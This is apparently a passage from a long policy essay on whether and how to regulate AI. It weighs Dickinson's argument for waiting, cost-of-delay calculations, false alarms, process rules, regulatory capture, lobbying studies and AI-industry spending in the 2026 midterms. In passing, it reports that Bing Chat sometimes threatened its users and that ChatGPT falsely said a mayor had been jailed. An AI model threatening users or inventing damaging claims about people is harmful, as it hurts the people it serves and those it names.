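Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes the fullest recent case for waiting on AI. A law professor at the University of Nebraska, he argues that existing law already covers most of the harm AI can do, that lawmakers cannot know enough to write good rules for a technology that changes quickly, and that new rules tend to protect the largest companies. He accepts that the law must sometimes change, but wants the changes to be "rare, modest, and general".

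### Whether existing law is enough

Dickinson, following the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, argues that American courts can deal with false statements by chatbots without a new statute. ChatGPT, for example, once produced a false claim that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Under defamation law, a plaintiff must show that the defendant published something false and damaging, and was at least careless in doing so, regardless of who or what composed it. In 1983 a Georgia court applied this law to a telephone company whose directory had misprinted a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". Dickinson makes a similar argument about websites that trick people into subscriptions, since the law of fraud covers deception in any form.

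Accidents are harder because an injured person usually has to show that somebody was careless or that a product was defective. Dickinson concedes that this may be impossible when a self-driving car swerves to avoid something that isn't there, and nobody can tell whether the code, the training data or some interaction of the two was to blame. But he points out that courts can hold a manufacturer liable without proof of fault, or presume it was careless unless it proves otherwise. In 2013 a federal court allowed a lawsuit over Toyotas that accelerated by themselves to proceed, even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify the exact software bug.

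All these cases have a known victim, a company to sue and a loss that money can roughly compensate for, but a catastrophe may have none of these. If a start-up with $100 million in assets causes $10 billion of damage, its victims will recover at most 1% of their losses, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the company little reason to worry about damage it could never pay for. Courts can also be slow. American smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954, and the companies paid no damages for about forty years. General law therefore looks well suited to everyday harms from AI, but poorly suited to the gravest risks in the international reports.

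### What lawmakers cannot know

Dickinson takes his second argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 that the knowledge an economy runs on exists only in pieces scattered among millions of people. To regulate self-driving cars well, a legislature would need to know what the sensors can do and how much risk people in each town would accept for convenience. Dickinson also notes that scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is bad for you, after at least a century of interest in the question, so he sees little hope of writing wise laws about generative AI now.

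Hayek's argument would count against all legislation, because legislatures have never had that kind of knowledge about anything. The EPA did not need to know how each driver weighed health against engine performance before it cut the lead in petrol. The argument is more persuasive against a law that specifies how to build a product than against one that limits the harm a product may do.

Dickinson's argument that detailed rules go out of date is stronger. Agencies must go through so many procedures to change a rule that they often leave an outdated one in place. He prefers broad standards such as "reasonable care", which a court can apply to facts nobody foresaw.

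He also adopts "permissionless innovation" from the policy analyst Adam Thierer, whose 2014 book has that title. Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that governments should restrict them only when there is clear evidence of harm. He worries most about the inventions that cautious laws prevent, because nobody can point to them and complain.

Economists have tried to measure this hidden loss in American drug law, for example. After Congress required companies in 1962 to prove that their drugs work, the number of new drugs each year fell by more than half. The economist Sam Peltzman blamed the law in 1973, and calculated that it had cost patients more than it saved them. His critics replied that the fall had begun before 1962 and had also happened in other countries.

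Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object instead to the numbers people use when they argue about catastrophe. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), which Casper and colleagues quote, they write that estimating the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) is "not meaningful", because there are no past data to check an estimate against. An insurer can price the risk of car crashes because it has records of millions of them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on speculative estimates. This position still allows for a wide range of laws on harms that people can observe.

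Narayanan also signed *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, the 2024 call for a high standard of evidence. In 2025 all seventeen signatories and three new colleagues set out what governments should do in the meantime, this time listing their company ties. They want governments to encourage developers to test models before release, require the major companies to disclose more about their safety practices, track harm after release, and protect outside researchers from lawsuits when they probe a model in good faith.

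They would judge the evidence by marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with older tools. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison, but any search engine would have turned up the same instructions, the marginal risk is small, however alarming the answer looks. They also suggest that governments agree in advance on which findings would trigger which policies. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear could still agree on what to do if it does. Dickinson would leave most of this to the courts.

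### Why some companies welcome regulation

Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the industry they ought to constrain. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler wrote that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An established company gains a great deal from a rule that keeps out competitors, while each customer loses only a little and may never notice. This is Mancur Olson's reasoning about small groups again, except that here the companies use their advantage to obtain a law. Stigler pointed out that the federal board in charge of American airlines had not allowed any new major carriers since 1938.

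Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added in 1983 that companies rarely get such rules on their own. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported it because they thought drinking on Sunday was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban. Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory predicts that some companies will welcome regulation, especially if it hurts their rivals more than it hurts them.

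Something like this happened with cigarettes when Philip Morris, the market leader, joined health charities in supporting the 2009 Tobacco Control Act, while its main rivals opposed it. The rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising make it harder to win smokers away from the best-known brand. In an older example, Minnesota required licensed lift operators in its larger cities in 1901. According to Dickinson, in 1902 the operators' union in St. Paul was planning to stop anyone without a licence from running a lift.

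Applied to AI, the theory predicts that some leading developers will ask for regulation, particularly for rules they already follow. A few do support regulation and spend money on it. But a company that sincerely fears its own product would do the same, so a company's support is poor evidence of capture. It is also poor evidence of whether the law is good policy, just as a ban on Sunday liquor sales may be good or bad policy whatever bootleggers stand to gain.

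Dickinson's main example of capture is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A wealthy property developer had paid for a ballot measure on privacy, and legislators rushed through their own bill to head it off. According to Dickinson, technology companies worked to shape the bill rather than kill it, and obtained favourable definitions and exceptions. The state's attorney general expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs. When a new agency later wrote detailed rules, the companies lobbied it as well.

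Dickinson acknowledges that the act gave Californians meaningful new rights and prompted other places to consider similar laws. This is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that the real choice is between the status quo and "whatever Google might wish the law to be". The case is better evidence that companies can weaken a law than that the public would have been better off without it.

### When waiting costs less than acting

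A small calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose a hazard is real with probability p. If it is real, a year without a law does harm D. If it isn't, a law against it wastes C. A legislature can act now, or it can wait a year, find out the truth, and pass the law only if the hazard is real. Acting now has an expected cost of (1 − p)C and waiting has an expected cost of pD, so acting now is better when

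pD > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(C + D).

If p = 0.2, D = $10 billion and C = $1 billion, waiting costs $2 billion on average and acting costs $0.8 billion, so the legislature should act even though the hazard is probably not real. Any chance of a real hazard above about 9% would be enough to justify acting. If a needless law would waste $5 billion instead of $1 billion, acting costs $4 billion on average and waiting is better. The table shows these results and the effects of changing the values in other ways.

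| Case | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2, D = 10, C = 1 | 0.8 | 2 | Act |
| Costlier law (C = 5) | 4 | 2 | Wait |
| Less likely hazard (p = 0.05, C = 1) | 0.95 | 0.5 | Wait |
| C = 5, but the year brings no new information | 4 | 6 | Act |
| C = 5, but the harm is irreversible (D = 50) | 4 | 10 | Act |
| Law wastes 1 a year and lasts 20 years (C = 20) | 16 | 2 | Wait |

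Waiting is only worthwhile if the legislature learns something in the meantime. If it waits a year, learns nothing and then passes the law, its expected loss is 6, with 2 from the delay and 4 from the risk that the law is needless. Passing the law immediately would have meant an expected loss of only 4. If the legislature never acts, it loses an expected 2 every year, and from the third year on its total expected loss is greater than if it had passed the law at the start.

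Most research falls in between. Suppose a year of study has a probability q of settling the question, and the legislature acts if the study fails. Waiting then costs pD + (1 − q)(1 − p)C, which is less than the cost of acting now only if pD < q(1 − p)C. With C = 5, q has to be more than 0.5. A legislator who wants to wait for better evidence should therefore be able to say who is collecting it and why they are likely to get it.

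Irreversible harm raises D. The example assumes that the damage stops once a law passes, but CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. Similarly, a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded. If a year's delay causes five years' worth of damage, even the costlier law is better than waiting.

A law that is hard to repeal raises C. A law that wastes 1 a year costs 20 if it survives for twenty years, but only 2 if it expires after two years. In the second case, acting costs 1.6, which is less than waiting does. An expiry date can therefore make it reasonable to act on fairly weak evidence.

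The choice is harder for a slow legislature, which cannot simply wait a year and then act. If a law takes three more years to pass after the truth is known, the delay is four years and the expected loss is 8, which is a strong reason to start early. But the veto points that delay a law also make it hard to repeal, which is Dickinson's reason for not passing a bad one in the first place.

Narayanan and Kapoor would say that nobody can say what p is for the worst risks, and they may be right. But the legislature only needs to know whether p is above a threshold, which is about 9% in the first row of the table and 33% in the second. Knowing the threshold is little help if informed people's estimates of p range from 1% to 50%. Still, a legislature that refuses to estimate p has to choose, and if it waits, it acts as though p were below the threshold.

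### How often alarms are false

Supporters and opponents of precaution both appeal to history to show how often warnings prove wrong. Hansen and Tickner made the most systematic attempt to count such cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 "Late lessons" volume. They collected 88 alleged cases by searching the literature for claims of overregulation and health scares, and by asking academics, companies, campaign groups and think tanks for examples. They checked each case against reviews by international scientific bodies, or against national reviews and journal articles where no international review existed.

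A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to involve real risks. Acid rain, for example, had damaged some mountain forests in the eastern United States. In another third, such as long-term use of mobile phones, the evidence was still unsettled. The rest were mostly alarms that had led to no regulation, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, or cases in which critics had overlooked a second danger. For instance, banning nitrites in bacon to prevent cancer might have caused more botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning. American regulators kept nitrites but made producers use less.

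Only four cases met both conditions. In one, the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 in case a crop disease returned, which it didn't. In another, the United States required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, in 1977 because officials thought it caused cancer in people. In a third, American regulators were reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills germs.

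The fourth case was the most serious. After twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of swine flu in 1976, President Ford set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated, some of them died as a result, and the epidemic never came. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger. Officials feared they could not distribute it in time, and the committee never properly discussed the idea.

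Hansen and Tickner's count is not enough to support their conclusion that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced". Four out of 88 is about 5% of the cases critics complained about, most of which came from a handful of books. Measuring how often precaution goes wrong would require a full list of precautionary rules, or of warnings, and nobody has compiled one.

The conditions for counting a case as a false alarm are also strict. Unsettled cases don't count, so if half of them proved harmless, the total would rise from four to about 19, or more than a fifth of all cases. Mobile phones may be one of these, since a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link with brain cancer. A rule that was far too expensive for a real but tiny risk doesn't count either, although many critics of regulation are concerned about exactly that kind of rule.

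The chapter appeared in a volume that favours precaution. The European Environment Agency presents the project behind it as showing how damaging it can be to neglect precaution. Another chapter, the agency's *More or less precaution?*, blames resistance to precaution on vested interests and on scientists who wait for very strong evidence. This does not make the count wrong, but it is a reason not to treat the count as a neutral audit.

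Dickinson chooses the opposite kind of example. He describes how the Catholic Church first praised the printing press and then listed the books it forbade, and how English kings licensed printers. Eighteenth-century critics thought novels would corrupt women. In 1899 a Brooklyn newspaper warned that magazines were spreading a "brain-rot contagion". In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for youth crime, the Senate held hearings, and frightened publishers agreed to censor themselves.

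These are good examples of people panicking about something new, but most of them differ from the other cases in this history. Kings and bishops feared the press because it threatened their power, and no body of experts had found that novels were hazardous. The comic book case would not meet Hansen and Tickner's first condition, because the publishers wrote the code themselves, though under threat of a law.

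Dickinson's best example of a physical danger is the lift. Nervous customers at a New York department store refused to use one in 1857, and the store removed it. States later passed laws on cables, brakes and operators, and New York barred women from operating lifts before seven in the morning. That rule was silly, but early lifts did kill people, as Dickinson says, and requiring a safety brake is hardly an overreaction.

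His footnotes contain more relevant cases from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that politicians respond to vivid fears without asking how likely the harm is. Sunstein cites the laws that followed the discovery of toxic waste under Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State, and the scare over Alar, a chemical growers sprayed on apples. If Sunstein is right, a focusing event can shorten the lag and still produce a badly aimed law.

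### Rules that produce evidence

In the terms of the calculation above, the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report* is a choice between risking C by acting early and risking D by waiting. A legislature can reduce both risks if it finds a low-burden way to learn faster, as Casper and colleagues propose.

Casper and colleagues distinguish process regulation from substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label requirement is process. They accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because those rules supply the missing evidence.

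Critics of waiting argue that good evidence will not appear on its own while legislators wait. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and a good safety record can mislead them. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down the dangers they find, since an opponent could use the documents in court.

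Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives, which fall into four types.

| Type | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Institutions (1) | A government institute to study risks, test systems and recommend good practice |
| Documentation (9) | Registration of frontier models; their basic features and intended uses; internal risk assessments; outside risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; security measures; computing resources; shutdown procedures |
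| Accountability (2) | Documents open to regulators in full and to the public with redactions; courts able to compare a defendant's documents with those of similar companies |
| Risk-mitigation practices (3) | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine of the 15 in full and five in part, while Britain and the United States had only the institute. California and New York have since made some of the others compulsory, but Congress has not.

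Someone who favours waiting might want these rules because they could make waiting the better choice. In the example of the costlier law, with C = 5, if a year of ordinary research has a 30% chance of settling whether the hazard is real, waiting costs 4.8 and acting now costs 4, so the legislature should pass the law at once. If reporting rules raise the chance to 80%, waiting costs 2.8, which is 1.2 less than acting now. The rules are then worth having as long as they cost less than 1.2, and they spare the industry a restriction that may be unwarranted. The figures are invented, and Casper and colleagues do not estimate how much their objectives would speed up research. If a company's lawyers draft its safety plan to reveal as little as possible, the plan might not speed up research at all.

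Opponents also worry that reporting will lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, and that a democracy should not need protection from information. That is a fair answer, although the line between process regulation and substantive regulation is not always clear. A duty to write a safety plan is process regulation, but Lori Trahan's outline for the FRONTIER Act would also let officials order a developer to fix inadequate safeguards, which comes close to substantive regulation.

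### Whether process rules escape capture

Casper and colleagues answer the complaint that their rules would be too burdensome by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding ones. This may reassure the large developers, but it strengthens the worry about regulatory capture. Dickinson warns that dominant companies present their own internal practices as "best practices", knowing that smaller rivals will struggle to match them. Casper and colleagues do not discuss capture among their counterarguments.

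Most of their objectives apply only to frontier developers, which considerably reduces the advantage that compliance costs give large companies. Suppose the paperwork costs $10 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 10% for one that takes in $100 million. A $500 million revenue threshold, like the one in the draft Great American AI Act, would exempt the smaller company. But a company just over the threshold would pay 2% of its revenue, forty times the share the $20 billion company pays, so the larger company would keep some of its advantage.

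Process rules could also weaken one of the causes of capture. Dickinson thinks regulators depend on companies partly because only the companies know how their systems behave. Mandatory reports and outside tests would give officials, journalists and competitors some of that knowledge. But companies would still have far more at stake than any voter, which is the other cause of capture, so developers would still lobby over what counts as an incident or an adequate test. If they also chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors would have a reason to be lenient. Dickinson also worries that an understaffed agency might pursue only the companies disliked by the politicians who oversee it.

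The proposal to let courts compare companies' documents should appeal to Dickinson more than the other proposals. He wants judges to decide what reasonable care means for AI, and he admits that victims may be unable to prove what went wrong inside an opaque system. A developer's risk assessments, compared with its competitors', would often be the best evidence a victim could get, but unless a law requires these assessments, a careful lawyer might advise the developer never to write them.

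## Whether political money changes what legislatures do

The three explanations of legislative lag lead to different expectations about political money. If organised opposition causes the delay, money spent against a bill should lower its chances of passing. If legislatures are slow even without opposition, most bills should fail however much anyone spends. People who think waiting is often right tend to worry about regulatory capture, so they expect some companies to spend heavily in favour of new laws.

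The effect of political money on what legislatures do is difficult to test because donors choose whom to support. An oil company that gives to senators who already oppose climate laws will see them vote its way even if the money makes no difference. It may also spend most when it expects to lose, which would make the money look useless even if it helped.

### Lobbying on the Waxman-Markey climate bill

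The American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually called Waxman-Markey after its sponsors, came closer than any other bill to capping American greenhouse gas emissions. It is also one of the best-measured cases of lobbying. The House passed it in the summer of 2009, but Democrats gave up on it in the Senate a year later. Companies spent over $700 million lobbying on it, about 14% of all federal lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010.

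In 2019 the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode published an estimate of what that money did. Lobbying records show how much a company spent, but often not whether it stood to gain or lose. As Meng explains in *Political lobbying and climate policy*, they inferred this by comparing share prices with a betting market on whether the bill would pass. If a company's shares typically fall by 0.5% when the bill's odds rise from 40% to 45%, investors must think that passing the bill would cost the company about 10% of its value (0.5% ÷ 0.05).

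Companies with more at stake spent more, whichever side they were on. Meng and Rode put these results into a model in which each company lobbies to raise or lower the bill's chance of passing. They found that companies that expected to lose from the bill, such as Ford, Boeing and Marathon Oil, lobbied more effectively than expected winners such as General Electric. According to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* (this EPIC is an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago), lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%, even though the expected winners spent more in total.

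A fall of 13 percentage points is large, but it does not show that lobbying caused the bill to fail. On these figures, the bill had a 45% chance of failing without lobbying and a 58% chance with it. If lobbying could only hurt the bill, the chance that it caused the failure is 13/58, or about 22%. Meng also lists other causes, including the death of Senator Ted Kennedy, which ended the Democrats' filibuster-proof majority, and President Obama's decision to put health care first.

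The study's best-known figure is a social cost of $60 billion. Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, explains that Meng and Rode took an existing estimate of $467 billion in climate damage from the bill's failure and multiplied it by 13%. An error in either number would affect the result. The 13% figure depends on the model and on whether gamblers and investors judged the bill sensibly. Waxman-Markey also attracted more lobbying than any other policy between 2000 and 2016, so it may be a poor guide to ordinary bills.

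Meng and Rode could not determine why the losers lobbied more effectively, but they told Gabbatiss that these companies may have been better at organising or gathering information, or may also have lobbied on related issues. Veto points are another possible explanation. In the earlier six-stage example, the bill had a 26% chance of passing. Opponents who cut its chance at one stage from 80% to 50% lower its overall chance to 16%, while supporters who make one stage certain raise it only to 33%.

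Spending more may not close that gap. *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy*, from emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reports that each extra dollar of lobbying had less effect than the one before, for both winners and losers.

### Ninety-eight issues chosen at random

Frank Baumgartner, Beth Leech and three other political scientists studied 98 randomly chosen federal issues that lobbyists were working on, rather than relying on one famous bill. They followed the issues for four years to see who won, using more than 300 interviews and data on over 1,200 organisations. They described the study in *Does Money Buy Power* (Leech et al., 2007) and published the full results in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009).

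Rich organisations were no more likely than poor ones to be on the winning side. The book's description on Chicago Reference says that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, and that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. If half of all sides were rich and half of all sides won, a figure of exactly 5% would still mean that rich sides won about 61% of the time and poor sides 39%. The true difference may well have been smaller. The study makes it unlikely that money decides most disputes, but it doesn't rule out a modest advantage for the richer side.

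Leech and colleagues attribute the weak result partly to alliances between businesses and citizens' groups. Businesses have more money, but the two often end up on the same side, so the total resources on each side of an issue tend to be fairly even. Money also can't buy some advantages. Banks spent decades trying to limit the growth of credit unions, which are member-owned non-profit lenders, and mostly lost because the public liked credit unions and a federal agency supported them.

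One of their cases fits the view that legislatures are slow even without opposition. In 1999 telephone companies and nearly 100 other groups set out to end a 3% tax on phone bills that dated from 1898. Nobody organised against them. The House passed the bill in May 2000 with only two votes against, but Senate leaders had other priorities and time ran out. Supporters got it attached to a spending bill, which the president vetoed for unrelated reasons. By the next Congress the budget surplus was gone and the bill no longer had a chance of passing.

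The sample of 98 issues leaves out any subject that nobody was lobbying on. A review from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, notes that money does secure a place in Washington politics, and that the concerns of poor people were absent from the agenda. The research also began before super PACs existed. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues return to the same issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to ask whether the winners are still winning and whether business has gained an advantage.

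### An experiment on donors' access to Congress

Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), dealt with the selection problem by running an experiment. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, emailed 191 House offices asking them to meet some of its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. In every district the members had given money to political campaigns. CREDO called them "local campaign donors" in its emails to a randomly chosen third of the offices and "local constituents" in the rest. It never claimed that they had given to the representative whose office it was emailing.

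| Most senior person who agreed to meet the group | "Donors" (64 offices) | "Constituents" (127 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Representative or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Legislative director or anyone more senior | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

Donors were no more likely to get a meeting, but they met more senior people. The percentages in the top row represent only eight and three offices, so the five-to-one ratio is very uncertain. But Kalla and Broockman calculate that a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

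The experiment did not show that the meetings changed anything. Nine more representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and it never came to a vote. The researchers say in a summary for the journal, *How Campaign Money Facilitates Access to Policymakers* (2015), that they can't be sure why the offices preferred donors. Staff may have hoped for money, assumed that donors knew more about policy, or read the word "donor" as a threat.

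### How money can protect existing policy and still look weak

These findings are compatible if money does more to keep a policy than to change one. Suppose defenders of existing policy win 60% of disputes when neither side has more money, and that having more money raises this to 76% but raises a challenger's chance only from 40% to 42%. If the richer side defends existing policy in 50 disputes and challenges it in another 50, it wins 38 as defender and 21 as challenger. In a sample of 100 disputes, those 59 wins are hard to distinguish from a coin toss, even though money raised a defender's chance of winning by 16 points.

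Leech and colleagues point out that policymaking is continuous and that earlier rounds have already settled many issues. A company that got the policy it wanted ten years ago may now have nothing to lobby for, and a study of current campaigns takes that policy as given.

Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests another way to reconcile the evidence. The political scientist Martin Gilens had found that the positions of the most powerful interest groups influence which policies the government adopts. Sunlight Foundation argues that these few groups can keep their influence while everyone else's spending cancels out.

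In American AI policy, the status quo favours different groups at different levels of government. Congress has no comprehensive AI law, so opponents of a federal safety law only have to keep things as they are. But California and New York do have laws, and companies that want Congress to preempt them have to win at every stage of the legislative process. That disadvantage may help explain why the Senate rejected the moratorium on state laws 99 to 1 despite the industry's money.

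### Who pays for the AI election campaigns

Leading the Future began in August 2025 and copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. According to the newsletter HR NEWS, the network's biggest donors are Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna, who together gave $25 million, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who each gave $12.5 million in 2025. The network wants a single national framework with light rules, and its critics say this mainly means stopping states from enforcing their own rules.

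Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to counter it. They want transparency rules for frontier AI companies and limits on chip exports, and they oppose preemption of state laws. Scripps News (2026), which reviewed federal election filings, says Public First Action, part of this network, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. HR NEWS describes a smaller Anthropic gift of $20 million in February, and cites a report in The Intercept that the company gave on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

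| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $125 million in 2025, by its own count (HR NEWS) | $80 million (Scripps News) |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million (NDTV Profit) | Over $63 million, by its own count (NDTV Profit) |
| Part spent on general-election races by late October | $7.4 million (HR NEWS) | $1.1 million (HR NEWS) |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled (NDTV Profit) | 10 of 17 (NDTV Profit) |

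The general-election figures come from The Intercept's analysis of federal filings. The totals are harder to compare because each network has several committees and a nonprofit, and reporters do not all count the same ones. For example, Leading the Future's $125 million covers the whole network, while the filing for its main committee showed $50.3 million.

Both networks are small next to the largest donors. NDTV Profit reports that Fairshake spent $166 million on the election and Elon Musk more than $445 million.

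### Why a high win rate does not show influence

Leading the Future won 89% of its decided races and Public First won 59% of its races. These win rates don't show whether the money changed any results, because a donor can have a perfect record by backing only candidates who were already certain to win.

If 40 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates had a 95% chance of winning without its help, and the other eight had a 40% chance, about 41 would win on average (40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.4 = 41.2). If five of Public First's 17 candidates had a 95% chance without its help, and the other twelve had a 45% chance, about ten would win (5 × 0.95 + 12 × 0.45 = 10.15). These odds are invented, but they reproduce both groups' records even if the groups had no influence on the results.

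A group's influence on elections is how much its money changes each candidate's chances of winning, added up over all the races. A group that raised ten candidates' chances from 40% to 55% would gain 1.5 seats on average. It would still lose almost half its races on average, so its win rate would be much lower than that of a group that gave to ten certain winners.

Leading the Future chose many likely winners. By late October, only 31% of its general-election money had gone to competitive races, according to HR NEWS. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) describes two of the Senate candidates the super PAC backed, in Louisiana and Oklahoma, as front-runners, and President Trump had endorsed both. Pro-Israel groups have a similar record. The New Arab's *US midterms 2026* (2026) reports that 169 of the 185 candidates they backed won (91%),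 although one group lost its most expensive race after spending close to $30 million.

Primaries are a somewhat better test, because in a safe seat the primary usually decides who goes to Congress. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries. The network thought money did more there to make candidates known and to shape their views on AI. It claimed early victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois, but the candidates it backed may already have been front-runners.

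Political groups cannot be sure how the candidates they help elect will vote. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. The group also backed Jay Obernolte in his primary, but he later introduced the FRONTIER Act.

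Spending on safe seats makes more sense if the money is meant to buy access. Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that donors can get meetings with senior officials they haven't given to, and a candidate who is sure to win will be in office to hold those meetings. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", so access to a minority of senators may be enough to block a bill.

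### The Alex Bores primary

The most famous race of the AI campaign was the Democratic primary in Manhattan on June 23, 2026, for the House seat of Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future had named him as its first target.

The network spent about $8 million against Bores. Public First spent $15 million supporting him according to NDTV Profit, or $13.2 million according to HR NEWS, which took its total from a Wikipedia tally of federal filings. Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1%, Bores 35% and Jack Schlossberg 11%.

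The side with less money won only if we count just the two AI networks. A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, also spent $10 million to promote Lasher. Together with Leading the Future's money, that brought spending against Bores or for Lasher to about $18 million, more than Public First spent on Bores by either count. Lasher also had endorsements from Bloomberg, Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul.

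Nobody can say whether Bores would have won without the attacks. He would have caught up if about one voter in fifty had switched from Lasher to him. Advertising worth $8 million might well have swayed that many people against him, but it might also have won him votes. HR NEWS reports that many observers thought the attacks helped Bores by letting him run as an enemy of the AI industry. Bores said the spending "served to elevate the issue of AI".

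The victory also cost Leading the Future further donations. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. In October Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. The race also mobilised supporters of regulation.

Both AI networks then largely stayed out of close races. The Intercept found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections, and suggested they retreated when they saw how voters felt about AI and data centers. Leading the Future still had $34 million in late October, so it had not run out of money.

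### The November results and the exit polls

Leading the Future's biggest gamble failed in November, when Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. NDTV Profit puts the network's spending on her at over $4.1 million. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) give $4.8 million in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* and attribute it to Building the Future, a closely linked super PAC. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, the network's Republican arm spent over $500,000 each on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, who also lost.

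Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports regulation, started in June 2026 to oppose groups like Leading the Future. It did better with its main targets, Flint and the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, who both lost. It spent more than $1 million against Flint and, the Daily Caller News Foundation reports, a similar sum against Gomez.

The three losing Leading the Future candidates named here were all Republicans, in a year when Democrats won both chambers. Several Republicans whom Public First supported also lost. The simplest explanation is a national swing against the party, which would have hurt these candidates whatever AI groups spent. In Texas, Musk spent about $224 million to support Republicans, but Democrats still won nearly every statewide race.

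Voters were wary of AI. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said it would harm society more than help it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters and that large majorities did not want one in their community. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centers.

But few people chose a candidate mainly because of AI. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites an October poll in which fewer than 1% of voters called AI and data centers the most important issue in their vote for Congress. In a recent Gallup poll, the subject ranked tenth out of eleven. *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026) found that inflation and corruption weighed heavily on Republicans.

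Most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats, but CBS News found that most Republicans also opposed new ones in their area and still largely voted Republican. The city votes are clearer evidence, though they concern land and local services. A person who dislikes a data center may have no view on safety tests for AI models. Cato also notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and some dealt only with approvals or zoning.

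### Legislators who avoid the subject

Election results can't show whether some legislators avoided legislating on AI because they feared becoming the next target. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI safety. Bores said its donors wanted to make an example of him. Both oppose the group, but it announces its targets in advance and presumably expects other politicians to notice.

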